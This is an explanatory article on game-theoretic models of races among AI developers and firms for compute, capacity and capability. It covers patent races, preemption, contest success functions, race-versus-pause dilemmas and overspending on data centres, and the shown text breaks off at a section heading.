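# Game-theoretic models of races for compute and capability among AI developers

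## What a race model contains

A race model describes mathematically how two or more players spend money and effort to get ahead of each other. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Around 1980, economists were building race models of firms pursuing the same patent, and other scholars built them for states accumulating weapons. Researchers have since adapted both kinds of model to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to the United States and China, which compete to develop artificial intelligence. These players accumulate compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems) and capability (how much an AI system can do).

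Given assumptions about costs, the prize and the information available to players, a race model predicts how heavily they invest, whether the leader pulls further ahead, and whether anyone slows down for safety. Changing a single assumption can reverse these results, so it helps to know the parts of a model before looking at specific ones.

### From compute to capability

Developers buy compute because more of it has fairly reliably produced better systems. The frontier is the highest capability any player has reached. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's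 score on MMLU-Pro, a broad question-and-answer test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would lift a model from 50 percent correct to about 69. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. The link is looser below the frontier, and a single company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than fortyfold.

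Developers also earn revenue from the chips they use for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half to serve customers. Its capacity grew from roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer ordering capacity can only guess how the race will stand when the data centre is ready.

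Most race models treat capability as one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure such a number from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests. They gave each AI model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, reaching 50 percent when C = D. The fit is decent, though they grant that no single number captures capability cleanly. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. A race model with one number per player cannot represent a company that leads in coding but trails in vision.

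### Players, actions and stocks

A race model needs at least two players and a choice for each to make. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of all its past speeds, so two years at full speed and a third year at zero add 2. Capability here is a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up over time. The firm with the larger stock is the leader and the other is the follower. A firm races at speed 1, pauses at speed 0, and paces when it holds its development to the speed at which safety advances, which lies between the two.

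Other models divide time into rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a company gains 1.0 units of progress in each round of safe development and 1.5 in each round of unsafe development. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Over nine rounds, a company that always develops unsafely reaches 13.5, compared with 9 for one that always develops safely.

Neither of these stocks shrinks, which is a reasonable assumption for knowledge but less so for hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as giving its servers and networking equipment useful lives of about six years. Models of physical capacity therefore subtract depreciation. If a sixth of the stock drops out each year, a firm with 600 units must buy 100 a year to maintain its capacity, and a leader that stops replacing hardware gradually loses its lead.

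### Prizes and information

The prize is what a player gains from finishing first or from holding the lead. In a patent race it is usually a lump sum for the winner. Models of AI races more often use a stream of profit that rises with a player's own capability and falls with its rival's. The relative size of these two effects determines whether equal advances leave both players better or worse off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures rivalry. A country that pauses while its opponent advances becomes less secure for any positive ψ. If both advance by one unit, each gains 0.5 in security when ψ = 0.5 and loses 0.5 when ψ = 1.5, not counting the danger of the technology itself. Fudenberg and Koh assume the milder case, in which equal advances raise both firms' profits.

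A race model also specifies what players can observe about each other, and when. The simplest assumption is that players see each other's stocks immediately. A monitoring lag, the time before a player learns what its rival has done, relaxes that assumption. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed period, until deployment. One thing a rival could observe is pretraining loss, a measure of how well an AI model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who is Anthropic's chief science officer, finds that this loss predicts the AI model's strength at that point well. It doesn't cover the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the AI model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things, so a rival that saw only the loss would have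 an incomplete view of the stock.

### Choosing once, or watching and responding

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This concept is often enough to analyze a model in which all players choose once, at the same time. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, the early patent models of Loury (1979) and of Lee and Wilde (1980) had this form, with a single investment choice per firm, and so did the AI race of Armstrong and colleagues (2016). Such a model can still include a head start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, takes the capability gap between two states as given when each decides whether to race or pause. But players in these models cannot react to each other, for instance by giving up when a rival pulls ahead or slowing down when a rival does.

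Nash equilibrium is too permissive when players can watch the stocks change and respond, because it allows empty threats. Suppose a follower is deciding whether to build a data centre. If it stays out, the leader earns 10 and the follower earns 0. If it builds, the leader can share the market, which earns each of them 4, or start a price war, which loses each of them 1. The leader threatens a price war if the follower builds, and the follower believes it and stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the leader never has to fight and neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. But the threat is empty, because if the follower did build, the leader would earn more by sharing the market than by fighting.

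Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' threats and promises would be worth carrying out after any sequence of moves, including sequences the players never expect. In the example, the only such equilibrium is the one in which the follower builds and the leader shares. A leader that wants to keep the follower out has to make entry unprofitable beforehand, for instance by building so much capacity that a newcomer could not recover its costs. Economists call this preemption.

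Many later models narrow the equilibrium concept further to Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current stocks and not on how they arose. Suppose two firms are tied at capability 10. They may have advanced side by side, or they may have agreed to stop at 8 before one cheated and the other caught up. Under a Markov strategy, a firm behaves the same way in both cases, so it cannot punish the cheating. This restriction makes the mathematics tractable, and a single firm loses nothing by following it if its rival does too, since Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their game some Markov strategy is always a best reply to a Markov strategy. But it excludes agreements that depend on remembering who cheated, so a model with no restraint in Markov perfect equilibrium may still permit some in subgame-perfect equilibrium.

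### Turning effort into a chance of winning

Effort rarely guarantees victory. A contest success function is a formula that turns the players' efforts or stocks into their chances of winning. The ratio form divides own effort by total effort:

p = x / (x + y)

In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a player that makes an effort of 2 against a rival's 1 wins with probability 2/3. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives a more general version, which applies a function γ to each effort before taking the share and sets the chance at one half when neither player makes any effort. The function is usually a power, x^r, after the economist Gordon Tullock. A higher r makes effort more decisive. With efforts of 2 and 1, increasing r from 1 to 2 raises the first player's chance from 2/3 to 4/5.

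The logistic form depends on the difference between the stocks:

p = e^x / (e^x + e^y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y))

*Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) credits Hirshleifer with the first study of functions in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the players' stocks. Under the logistic form, which is of this type, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning whether the stocks are 2 and 1 or 101 and 100. Under the ratio form, the leader's chance is 67 percent in the first case and barely more than half in the second. A player with no stock against a rival with 1 has a 27 percent chance under the logistic form and no chance under the ratio form.

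Whether a ratio or a logistic contest suits AI better depends partly on what x measures. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in the regression that Mertens and colleagues ran, a logistic contest in capability is equivalent to a ratio contest in compute, because e^(k ln c) equals c^k, where c is compute. A modeller who replaces compute with capability but keeps the same formula therefore changes how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning.

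These formulas have some justification beyond convenience. Skaperdas (1996) derived the ratio family from a few axioms, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) extends the derivation to players who differ. One axiom requires that two players' relative chances of winning stay the same when a third drops out. If three players make efforts of 2, 1 and 1, their chances are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If one of the weaker players drops out, the chances become 2/3 and 1/3, which is still two to one. This axiom is doubtful for AI developers. If two of three companies sell near-copies of the same product, the exit of one should mostly help the other.

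The output can represent each firm's share of a prize that both enjoy, rather than a probability, as in the main example of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

### Hazard rates and the value of the future

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event may be a discovery or a catastrophe, which in most of these models means an event caused by unsafe AI that destroys all players' payoffs. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event does not happen within t years is e^(−ht). If h is 5 percent a year, the chance of no event in ten years is about 61 percent.

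Now take one unit of profit a year, for ever. A player with discount rate r values a unit that arrives in t years at e^(−rt) today. If a catastrophe would end the stream, the unit also has to survive that long, so its value falls to e^(−rt) × e^(−ht). Adding up over all future time gives

1 / (r + h)

With a discount rate r of 5 percent and no hazard, the stream is worth 20. A hazard of 5 percent cuts that to 10. The hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and whoever expects the most future profit loses the most from it.

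Hazard rates can also produce a contest of the ratio form, with the rates taking the place of efforts. If one laboratory makes a discovery at a rate of 10 percent a year and another, independently, at 5 percent, the faster one makes the discovery first with probability 10/15, or 2/3.

Models differ in whom a catastrophe harms and in whether stopping development ends the danger. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a failed safety draw wipes out only the payoff of the company that ran the risk, so its rival has no stake in that company's caution. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it ends when development ends. Stopping raises the value of the stream from 10 back to 20 in the example above. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a system that is already ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, so a pause is worth less, at least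 at first.

### Two small games

Much of the argument about AI races is about which of two games the players are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, builds both games from the same elements. In an example that fits its set-up, winning the race is worth 10, losing it is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to everyone. If neither player races, both get 0. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe; if both race, each is equally likely to win.

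Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent whenever at least one player races. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whether the rival pauses (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). Both therefore race and get −4.5, though both would prefer the 0 from pausing together.

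Raise the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent and leave everything else alone:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Race** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now each player prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria in which the players do not randomise, either both pausing or both racing, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a player should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. The switch between the games comes at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, where racing alone is worth zero.

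The second table assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer independently had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe with both racing would be 36 percent and the payoff would be −32.4. Pausing would then be the best choice even against a rival that races, so there would be no dilemma.

Racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so seeing two developers race does not show which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who indicated in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined it. Such statements do not settle the question, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race and would say the same. The games can be told apart by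 how a developer acts once it *knows* that its rival has stopped, since it keeps racing in the prisoner's dilemma but stops in the assurance game. However, a developer that expects to meet the same rival again may stop only because it fears retaliation, so this test is reliable only if the rival could not respond in time.

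## Patent and capacity races between firms

### Races without memory

In the earliest patent-race models, a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, has each of n identical firms pay a sum x once, at the start. The payment gives the firm a constant hazard rate of discovery, h(x), and the first firm to discover takes the whole prize. If P is the value of the prize on the day of discovery, r the discount rate and a the sum of the rivals' hazard rates, a firm's expected profit is

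P × h(x) / (r + a + h(x)) − x

The fraction is the ratio-form contest success function with the discount rate r added to the denominator, because a prize is worth less the later it is won.

More rivalry can raise or lower a firm's spending. A firm responds to a stronger rival by spending more if its hazard rate exceeds a + r, and less if its hazard rate is below that level. With two or more identical firms, each firm's hazard rate is below a + r, so every further entrant reduces what each firm spends. The first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking. The table shows this for illustrative values: a prize of 100, a discount rate of 5 percent and h(x) = 0.1√x.

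| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected years to discovery | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 77 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 24.9 | 1.4 | 68 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 36.5 | 0.8 | 60 |

Loury finds that too many firms enter and that they spend more than would maximise their joint profit, because each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances of winning. If research has increasing returns at low levels of spending, firms keep entering until expected profit is zero.

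Lee and Wilde (1980) replaced Loury's lump sum with spending at a rate x that continues until one firm succeeds, so expected profit becomes (P × h(x) − x) / (r + a + h(x)). Under this assumption, extra rivals make each firm spend *more*. A firm that succeeds gains the prize but gives up the value of still being in the race. Extra rivals lower that value, so the firm gains more by succeeding today. The effect of competition on a firm's effort therefore depends on whether it commits the money up front or spends it as the race goes on. Building a data centre resembles Loury's lump sum, while paying researchers and buying electricity is closer to Lee and Wilde's continuing spending.

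No firm can get ahead or fall behind in either model because progress does not accumulate, so none has a reason to give up before the discovery. When progress does accumulate, the outcome can be very different.

### How a small lead can end a race

Suppose two firms, A and B, each need three steps to reach a prize of 10. They take turns, starting with A. On its turn, a firm either pays 3 for one step or leaves the race for good. If either firm were alone, it would pay 9 to finish and make a profit of 1.

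Backward induction solves the game by working back from the end, counting only the costs still to come. A firm with one step left pays 3, takes the prize and is 7 better off, whatever its rival's position. A firm with two steps left should therefore quit if its rival has only one left, since the rival will finish on its next turn. If both have two steps left, the firm whose turn it is takes a step, its rival quits for the reason just given, and the first firm finishes, having paid 6 for a prize of 10.

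Next, suppose the firm to move has three steps left and its rival has two. If the firm takes a step, both have two left and the rival moves next, so the rival wins. The step would waste 3, so the firm quits. B is in this position after A's first step.

| Steps left, firm to move | Steps left, rival | Best choice of the firm to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | Step and win |
| 2 | 1 | Quit |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Step, and win |
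| 3 | 1 or 2 | Quit |
| 3 | 3 | Step, and win |

A therefore takes its first step, B drops out, and A completes the other two steps at its own pace for a profit of 1. B has the same costs as A and values the prize equally, so it loses only because it moves second. B could not make A quit by taking a step anyway, because A would already have spent its first 3 and would still gain by spending another 6 to win a prize worth 10.

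The winner of this race is never in doubt, but *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that the follower quits just as readily when it has a real chance of winning. In the model, a firm's hazard rate of discovery rises with its experience, the time it has spent on research. Research costs more than its expected return at first and less later. One firm could profit alone, but two would both expect a loss if neither ever quit. Both gain experience at the same pace, so the firm that started first stays ahead in experience, though either may make the discovery.

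Suppose both firms in a patent race keep investing. The leader eventually has enough experience to expect a profit from staying to the end even against a rival, and from then on it will not leave. The follower, which has less experience, still expects a loss at that point, so it quits. But until then its spending gives it only a small chance of an early discovery, which does not justify the cost of the research, so it should have quit sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage back to the start, so the follower never enters, however small the leader's head start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

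The argument that a head start can preempt a rival holds only if the patent is worth too little for both firms to profit while competing to the end. If both could profit, neither would have a reason to leave. The argument also relies on subgame perfection. If firms could commit to doing research no matter what, the follower could do so and drive the leader out.

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004) analyses a race in which firms, unlike those in the three-step game, can speed up: one step costs 1, two steps in the same turn cost 4, and the prize is worth between 6 and 7. If both firms start four steps from the finish, the first mover takes two steps at once, its rival gives up, and the winner goes the rest of the way one step at a time. If both start three steps away, the first mover takes single steps throughout and spends only 3, but its lead depends on being able to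 respond with a double step if the rival moves, which would bring its spending to 5. A leader that could borrow no more than 3 would be unable to respond this way, and its rival would know it. A credit limit can therefore change the outcome of a race even if the winner would not have exceeded it.

Osborne's race simplifies an earlier one in Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition otherwise affects the winner only in the first stage. The order of moves can decide the race, but a firm's chances also depend on how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. Harris and Vickers concluded that an incumbent monopolist may have little to fear from potential competitors in a patent race.

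### Why effort peaks when firms are level

When firms can see each other's moves and progress is certain, the follower's effort drops to zero. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) makes this result less extreme by letting chance affect how fast a firm progresses at its chosen level of effort. In the main model, a single number measures which firm is ahead and by how much, so one firm's progress cancels the other's. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In a second model, which tracks the two firms' positions separately, these results hold only under certain conditions.

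A firm's effort depends on how much one more step would improve its prospects. Suppose the prize is 10 and, after allowing for future costs, a firm expects 9 when it is two steps ahead, 6 when one step ahead, 1 when level and 0.2 when one step behind. Level firms expect so little because both foresee an expensive fight. A step is worth 5 to a level firm, since it raises the expected payoff from 1 to 6. It is worth 3 to a firm that already leads by one, and only 0.8 to a firm one step behind, because catching up would bring it into that expensive fight. Followers are therefore discouraged. They put in less effort and fall further behind, and the leader can eventually relax as well.

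People in laboratory experiments do not follow the pattern closely. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experimental test of the similarly titled 1987 model, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, but investment tended to rise with progress anyway. The prediction that effort peaks at a tie seems more reliable than the prediction that followers give up, at least for people playing for laboratory stakes. Kassab and Xie, in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran races with no fixed last period and found the highest average effort among tied players.

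### Leapfrogging

According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower has a reason to stay in the race only if it can become the favourite. In the ε-preemption model, some chance of winning is not enough. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways a firm that is behind might overtake the leader's stock of progress.

In some models of patent races, research proceeds in stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable product, and the length of each stage is random. Suppose a firm in the second stage spends 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 20 percent a year, the patent is worth 100, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the firm is alone in that stage, its expected payoff is (0.2 × 100 − 10) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If two firms are in the second stage, either may lose the patent to its rival, so the rival's success rate is added to the denominator and each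 firm's expected payoff is 10 / 0.45, or about 22.

Once one firm makes the preliminary invention, its rival, still in the first stage, quits. Further research would cost the rival 6 a year for a 20 percent yearly chance of gaining 22, which is worth only 4.4 a year. Before either firm has made that invention, each has a 20 percent yearly chance of becoming the only firm in the second stage. That chance is worth 8 a year and also costs 6, so both stay in, even though both would expect a loss if neither ever quit. One firm still ends up alone, but because it made the preliminary invention first, not because it started earlier.

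The example leaves out experience. When experience raises the hazard rate in the first stage, a late starter may still compete, hoping to make the preliminary invention first and push the leader out. It has to do so before the leader has worked long enough to stay in the race even after being overtaken, so the breakthrough is worth less to the follower the later it comes. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower either never enters, works until the leader reaches that point and then gives up, or never leaves.

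The other route is secrecy. In a further model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research involves no luck, and the first firm to accumulate a fixed number of units of knowledge wins. In each period a firm can add zero, one or two units, and adding two costs more than twice as much as adding one. Neither firm sees its rival's choice until the period ends. If both reach the target in the same period, the one with more knowledge wins, and if they have the same amount, each has an even chance of winning.

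Suppose the prize is 100, one unit of progress costs 5 and two units cost 12. The leader is one unit from the target and the follower is two. If the follower were sure that the leader would go slowly, it would sprint, advancing two units at once to force a tie and get an even chance of 100 for a cost of 12. If it were sure that the leader would sprint, it would quit. But if the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would go slowly. No pair of predictable choices is stable, so both firms randomise. The leader sprints with probability 76 percent, which gives a sprinting follower a 24 percent chance of a tie. That chance is worth 12, exactly the cost of sprinting. The follower sprints with probability 14 percent and otherwise quits, which makes the leader indifferent between its two speeds.

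A follower two or more units behind cannot catch up within one period, so it quits, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. If the firms are level near the finish, both work at the faster pace. A race between firms that start level produces a burst of research followed by monopoly, and on average the firms spend the monopoly's entire profit on that burst. A larger prize changes nothing once the gap reaches two units, but it makes close rivals work harder and keeps level firms at the faster pace for more of the race, when much of their work is duplicated.

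The longer firms take to learn of each other's progress, the further behind a follower can be and still compete. If they learn of it twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower still competes is halved, and as the delay approaches zero the model returns to ε-preemption. AI developers have such a delay because they use systems internally before releasing them. More transparency between them would make it easier for a developer with a narrow lead to discourage the others, although Fudenberg and Koh find that it also makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain. Even with the delay, the follower's expected profit in the example is zero whether it sprints or quits. Fudenberg and colleagues do not regard this as a general result, and expect followers to make a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

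A follower may also gamble. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), firms can make steady progress or attempt a risky move, and the follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead. Before dropping out, the follower tries the risky move no matter how poor its average return, because it has little left to lose if the move fails. If the average return is middling, the leader also takes the risk when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to force it out.

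The possibility of such gambles affects firms that have not yet made them. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower that falls far enough behind switches to a "crazy" technology that puts it in the lead after a single success. Making that technology cheaper increases a distant follower's effort. It also reduces the follower's effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind is then less damaging and a long lead less profitable. A model with only one way of making progress would therefore overstate how much effort close rivals make.

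### Capacity as a commitment

Factories and data centres are also stocks, but a firm earns from them every year without having to reach a finishing line. Its rival's capacity lowers the price it can charge. Michael Spence modelled the resulting race in 1979. In his model, firms enter a new market, can build only so fast, and cannot undo what they have built.

The linear market that Osborne uses to study firms moving in sequence shows how the order in which firms build capacity affects their profits. Each unit of capacity earns a yearly profit, net of its own cost, of 12 minus the two firms' total capacity. A firm with capacity K therefore earns K × (12 − total), and its most profitable capacity is half the difference between 12 and its rival's capacity. If the firms choose at the same time, each builds 4 and earns 16. If one builds 6 before the other has started, the other's best response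 is to build only 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

Once the follower has built 3 units, the leader would do best with 4.5 rather than 6, which would earn it 20.25. If it could sell the excess at full price, it would, and a follower that foresaw the sale would build more than 3, leaving both firms at 4 again. The leader gains because it can't reverse its investment. Maskin and Tirole similarly define commitment as being tied to a move for a time, and give installed capital with little scrap value as an example. It matters just as much that the follower can observe the leader's capacity and respond, because overbuilding has no purpose if the follower has fixed its plans in advance.

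In Spence's race, a firm with a head start builds at full speed, past the capacity that would be most profitable if the follower's capacity were fixed, and the follower builds less as a result. This works only if the leader expands before the follower does. If the follower has already reached a capacity of 4, building 6 earns the leader 12 instead of 16, so the smaller firm can also protect itself by building early.

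*Capital as a Commitment* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) found that Spence's game has other equilibria, in which both firms stop building early. If each has built 3, total capacity is what a monopolist would choose, and each earns 18, more than the 16 it would earn if both had 4. A firm that expanded alone to 4.5 would earn 20.25. In equilibrium, each firm's strategy is to stay at 3 as long as the other does, but if either builds more, to build at full speed until both have 4. A firm that expands first therefore earns more only until its rival catches up, and then earns 16 forever. Expanding isn't worthwhile if the rival responds quickly and the firm is patient. The threat of renewed investment is credible because once one firm is building, the other's best reply is to build as well.

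A truce may be possible even when one firm has a head start. If one firm has 4 units of capacity and the other has 2, they earn 24 and 12 by stopping there. If both resumed building at the same speed, the follower would stop at about 3.3 units, when the leader had about 5.3, and they would earn about 17.8 and 11.1. Both prefer to stop, though the leader would lose much more if the truce broke down.

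These are Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state and so generally cannot punish past cheating. They can here because capacity never shrinks. A stock above 3 shows that a firm has cheated, and the others can respond without knowing the history. The strategies require an abrupt change in behaviour, from no investment at 3 to full speed just above it. The restraint does not benefit customers, because it keeps prices at the monopoly level. Unlike in the slowdowns that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firms face no catastrophe that restraint would avoid.

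Depreciation undermines the leader's commitment. Each time a unit wears out, the leader must decide whether to replace it, and with the follower at 3 it would rather let its capacity fall towards 4.5 than stay at 6. If 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, the fall takes more than five and a half years, and a follower that expands in the meantime faces a long stretch of low prices. If a sixth wears out each year, roughly in line with Google's six-year accounting life for servers, the fall takes about nineteen months. A follower may well be willing to wait that long, or to build now and accept the losses. If equipment lasts only one period, past investment commits neither firm, and each chooses a capacity of 4 every period. So a lead in land, buildings and power connections should deter rivals for longer than an equal lead in chips. The leader could maintain the deterrent by replacing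 its chips before they wear out, but it would be throwing away useful equipment.

### When leaders pull away

Preemption ends a race immediately, but in many races both firms stay active. If the leader works harder than its rival, its lead tends to grow, which economists call increasing dominance. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found several effects on the gap between the firms, and a general tendency for it to move in the direction in which their joint payoff is greater.

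A simplified calculation shows when the leader in a two-firm race works harder than the follower. Let L(g) and F(g) be the leader's and follower's expected payoffs when the gap between them is g. If the cost of effort rises with its square, each firm's effort is proportional to what it would gain from a small change in the gap. The leader gains L′(g) from widening the gap, and the follower gains −F′(g) from narrowing it. The leader therefore works harder when L′(g) exceeds −F′(g), or equivalently, when the combined payoff L(g) + F(g) rises with g.

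In the capacity example, two level firms earn 16 each, while a monopolist would earn 36. The leader gains 20 by taking the whole market, while its rival gains 16 by keeping a half share, so the leader has the stronger incentive to compete. But if the firms sell different products and many customers want both, level firms might each earn 10, while a leader would earn 13 and a follower 4. The leader then gains 3 from the gap and the follower loses 6, so the follower tries harder and the gap tends to close. Effort costs also matter. If level firms spend heavily against each other, as in the example with the prize of 10, their joint payoff is low, and this pushes them apart even if the product market does not.

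In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004), two firms innovate indefinitely, and the state of competition is the difference between their numbers of innovations. This seems closer to the position of AI developers than a contest for one patent does, because their profits continue after any particular system. Competition in the model is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is well ahead, to make its lead durable, and when it is behind, to regain the lead and avoid falling too far back to recover. A narrow leader may ease off, which gives the follower a chance to catch up. The follower's efforts are therefore partly defensive, and a rise in its spending may mean that it is close to falling behind for good rather than close to catching up.

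## Spending on AI data centres as a contest

A firm that builds data centres early may hold its rivals back, but the rivals can reason the same way, and together the firms may spend more than the market is worth to them. Economists can use a contest success function to calculate how much the firms spend.

### A prize of fixed size

Suppose n firms compete for a prize V under the simplest ratio form. A firm that spends x while its rivals spend y in total expects a profit of

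V × x / (x + y) − x

One more dollar raises the firm's expected prize by V × y / (x + y)², and it pays to keep spending until that gain falls to one dollar. If the firms are identical, y equals (n − 1)x, so the condition becomes V(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1. Each firm therefore spends

x = V(n − 1) / n²

and together they spend V(n − 1) / n. With a prize of 100, the results are:

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
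|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more firms enter, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the value of the prize. The firms gain nothing from this spending as a group, because the prize is 100 however much they spend. Two firms that spent 5 each would still have even chances, and each would expect a profit of 45 instead of 25. But if one firm spends 5, the other does best by spending about 17, which gives it an expected profit of 60. As in Loury's patent race, each firm ignores how much its extra spending reduces its rival's expected profit.

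The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If the formula uses x^r instead of x, equilibrium spending is r times as high, as long as the firms don't expect a loss. Two firms together spend 75% of the prize when r is 1.5 and all of it when r is 2.

### When the highest spender takes everything

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and the losers do not get their money back. With two firms and a prize worth $100, no predictable level of spending is stable. Each firm would want to outspend the other by a dollar, until spending reached $100 and winning brought no profit. A firm that expected its rival to spend $100 would then spend nothing, and the rival could win for a dollar.

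In equilibrium, both firms randomise, and each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. A firm that spends 40 beats its rival 40 percent of the time, so its expected prize is 40, the same as it paid. This is true of every other amount in the range. Each firm spends 50 on average, so expected total spending is 100, the whole value of the prize, and half the time the two firms together spend more than that.

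This result requires evenly matched firms. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one firm but only 60 to the other, perhaps because the second has fewer products that can use the technology. The stronger firm never needs to spend more than 60. The weaker one spends nothing 40 percent of the time, average total spending falls to 48, and the stronger firm expects a profit of 40.

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses an all-pay contest to model the development of AI that could match people across intellectual tasks. Only the most competitive teams take part, so there are unlikely ever to be many. A prize for an intermediate result improves research but also makes it more likely that some team reaches the final goal. Naudé and Dimitri worry less about wasted money than about a winner that builds an unsafe system. They recommend taxing AI and using public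 procurement to reduce the payoff from racing and encourage cooperation.

Whether a tax slows the race depends on what is taxed. In the two-firm ratio contest, a 30 percent tax on the prize cuts total spending from 50 to 35. A 30 percent tax on profit, with spending fully deductible, leaves total spending at 50 because it reduces the gain and the cost of each extra dollar by the same proportion.

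### A prize that grows with spending

A fixed prize is the wrong assumption for data centres, because it implies that the firms would do best as a group by spending almost nothing, yet data centres provide services that customers pay for. Suppose instead that total revenue is 20√X, where X is total spending on capacity, and that firms divide the revenue in proportion to their spending. More capacity then brings in more revenue, but at lower prices.

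| Firms | Total spending | Total revenue | Joint profit | Joint profit if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 | −75 |
| 5 | 324 | 360 | 36 | −144 |

Five firms spend 3.2 times as much as would maximise their joint profit. The last dollar each firm spends brings it a dollar of revenue, but 44 cents of that comes from its rivals, so total revenue rises by only 56 cents. In the last column, demand falls short of expectations after the firms have built, and their losses are larger the more they have built.

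Overbuilding is worse when demand is less elastic, because firms must then cut prices more to sell extra capacity. In the table, 1 percent more capacity lowers the price by 0.5 percent. If the price fell by only 0.2 percent, five firms would build 2.5 times the joint optimum instead of 3.2 times.

However, customers gain from the lower prices. With those gains included, the best level of spending in this example is 400, so even five firms build too little. Firms can therefore overspend from their own point of view and still underspend from society's. To show that they overspend from society's point of view, a model must assume that some of the spending only determines which firm gets the business.

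### The Bank for International Settlements model

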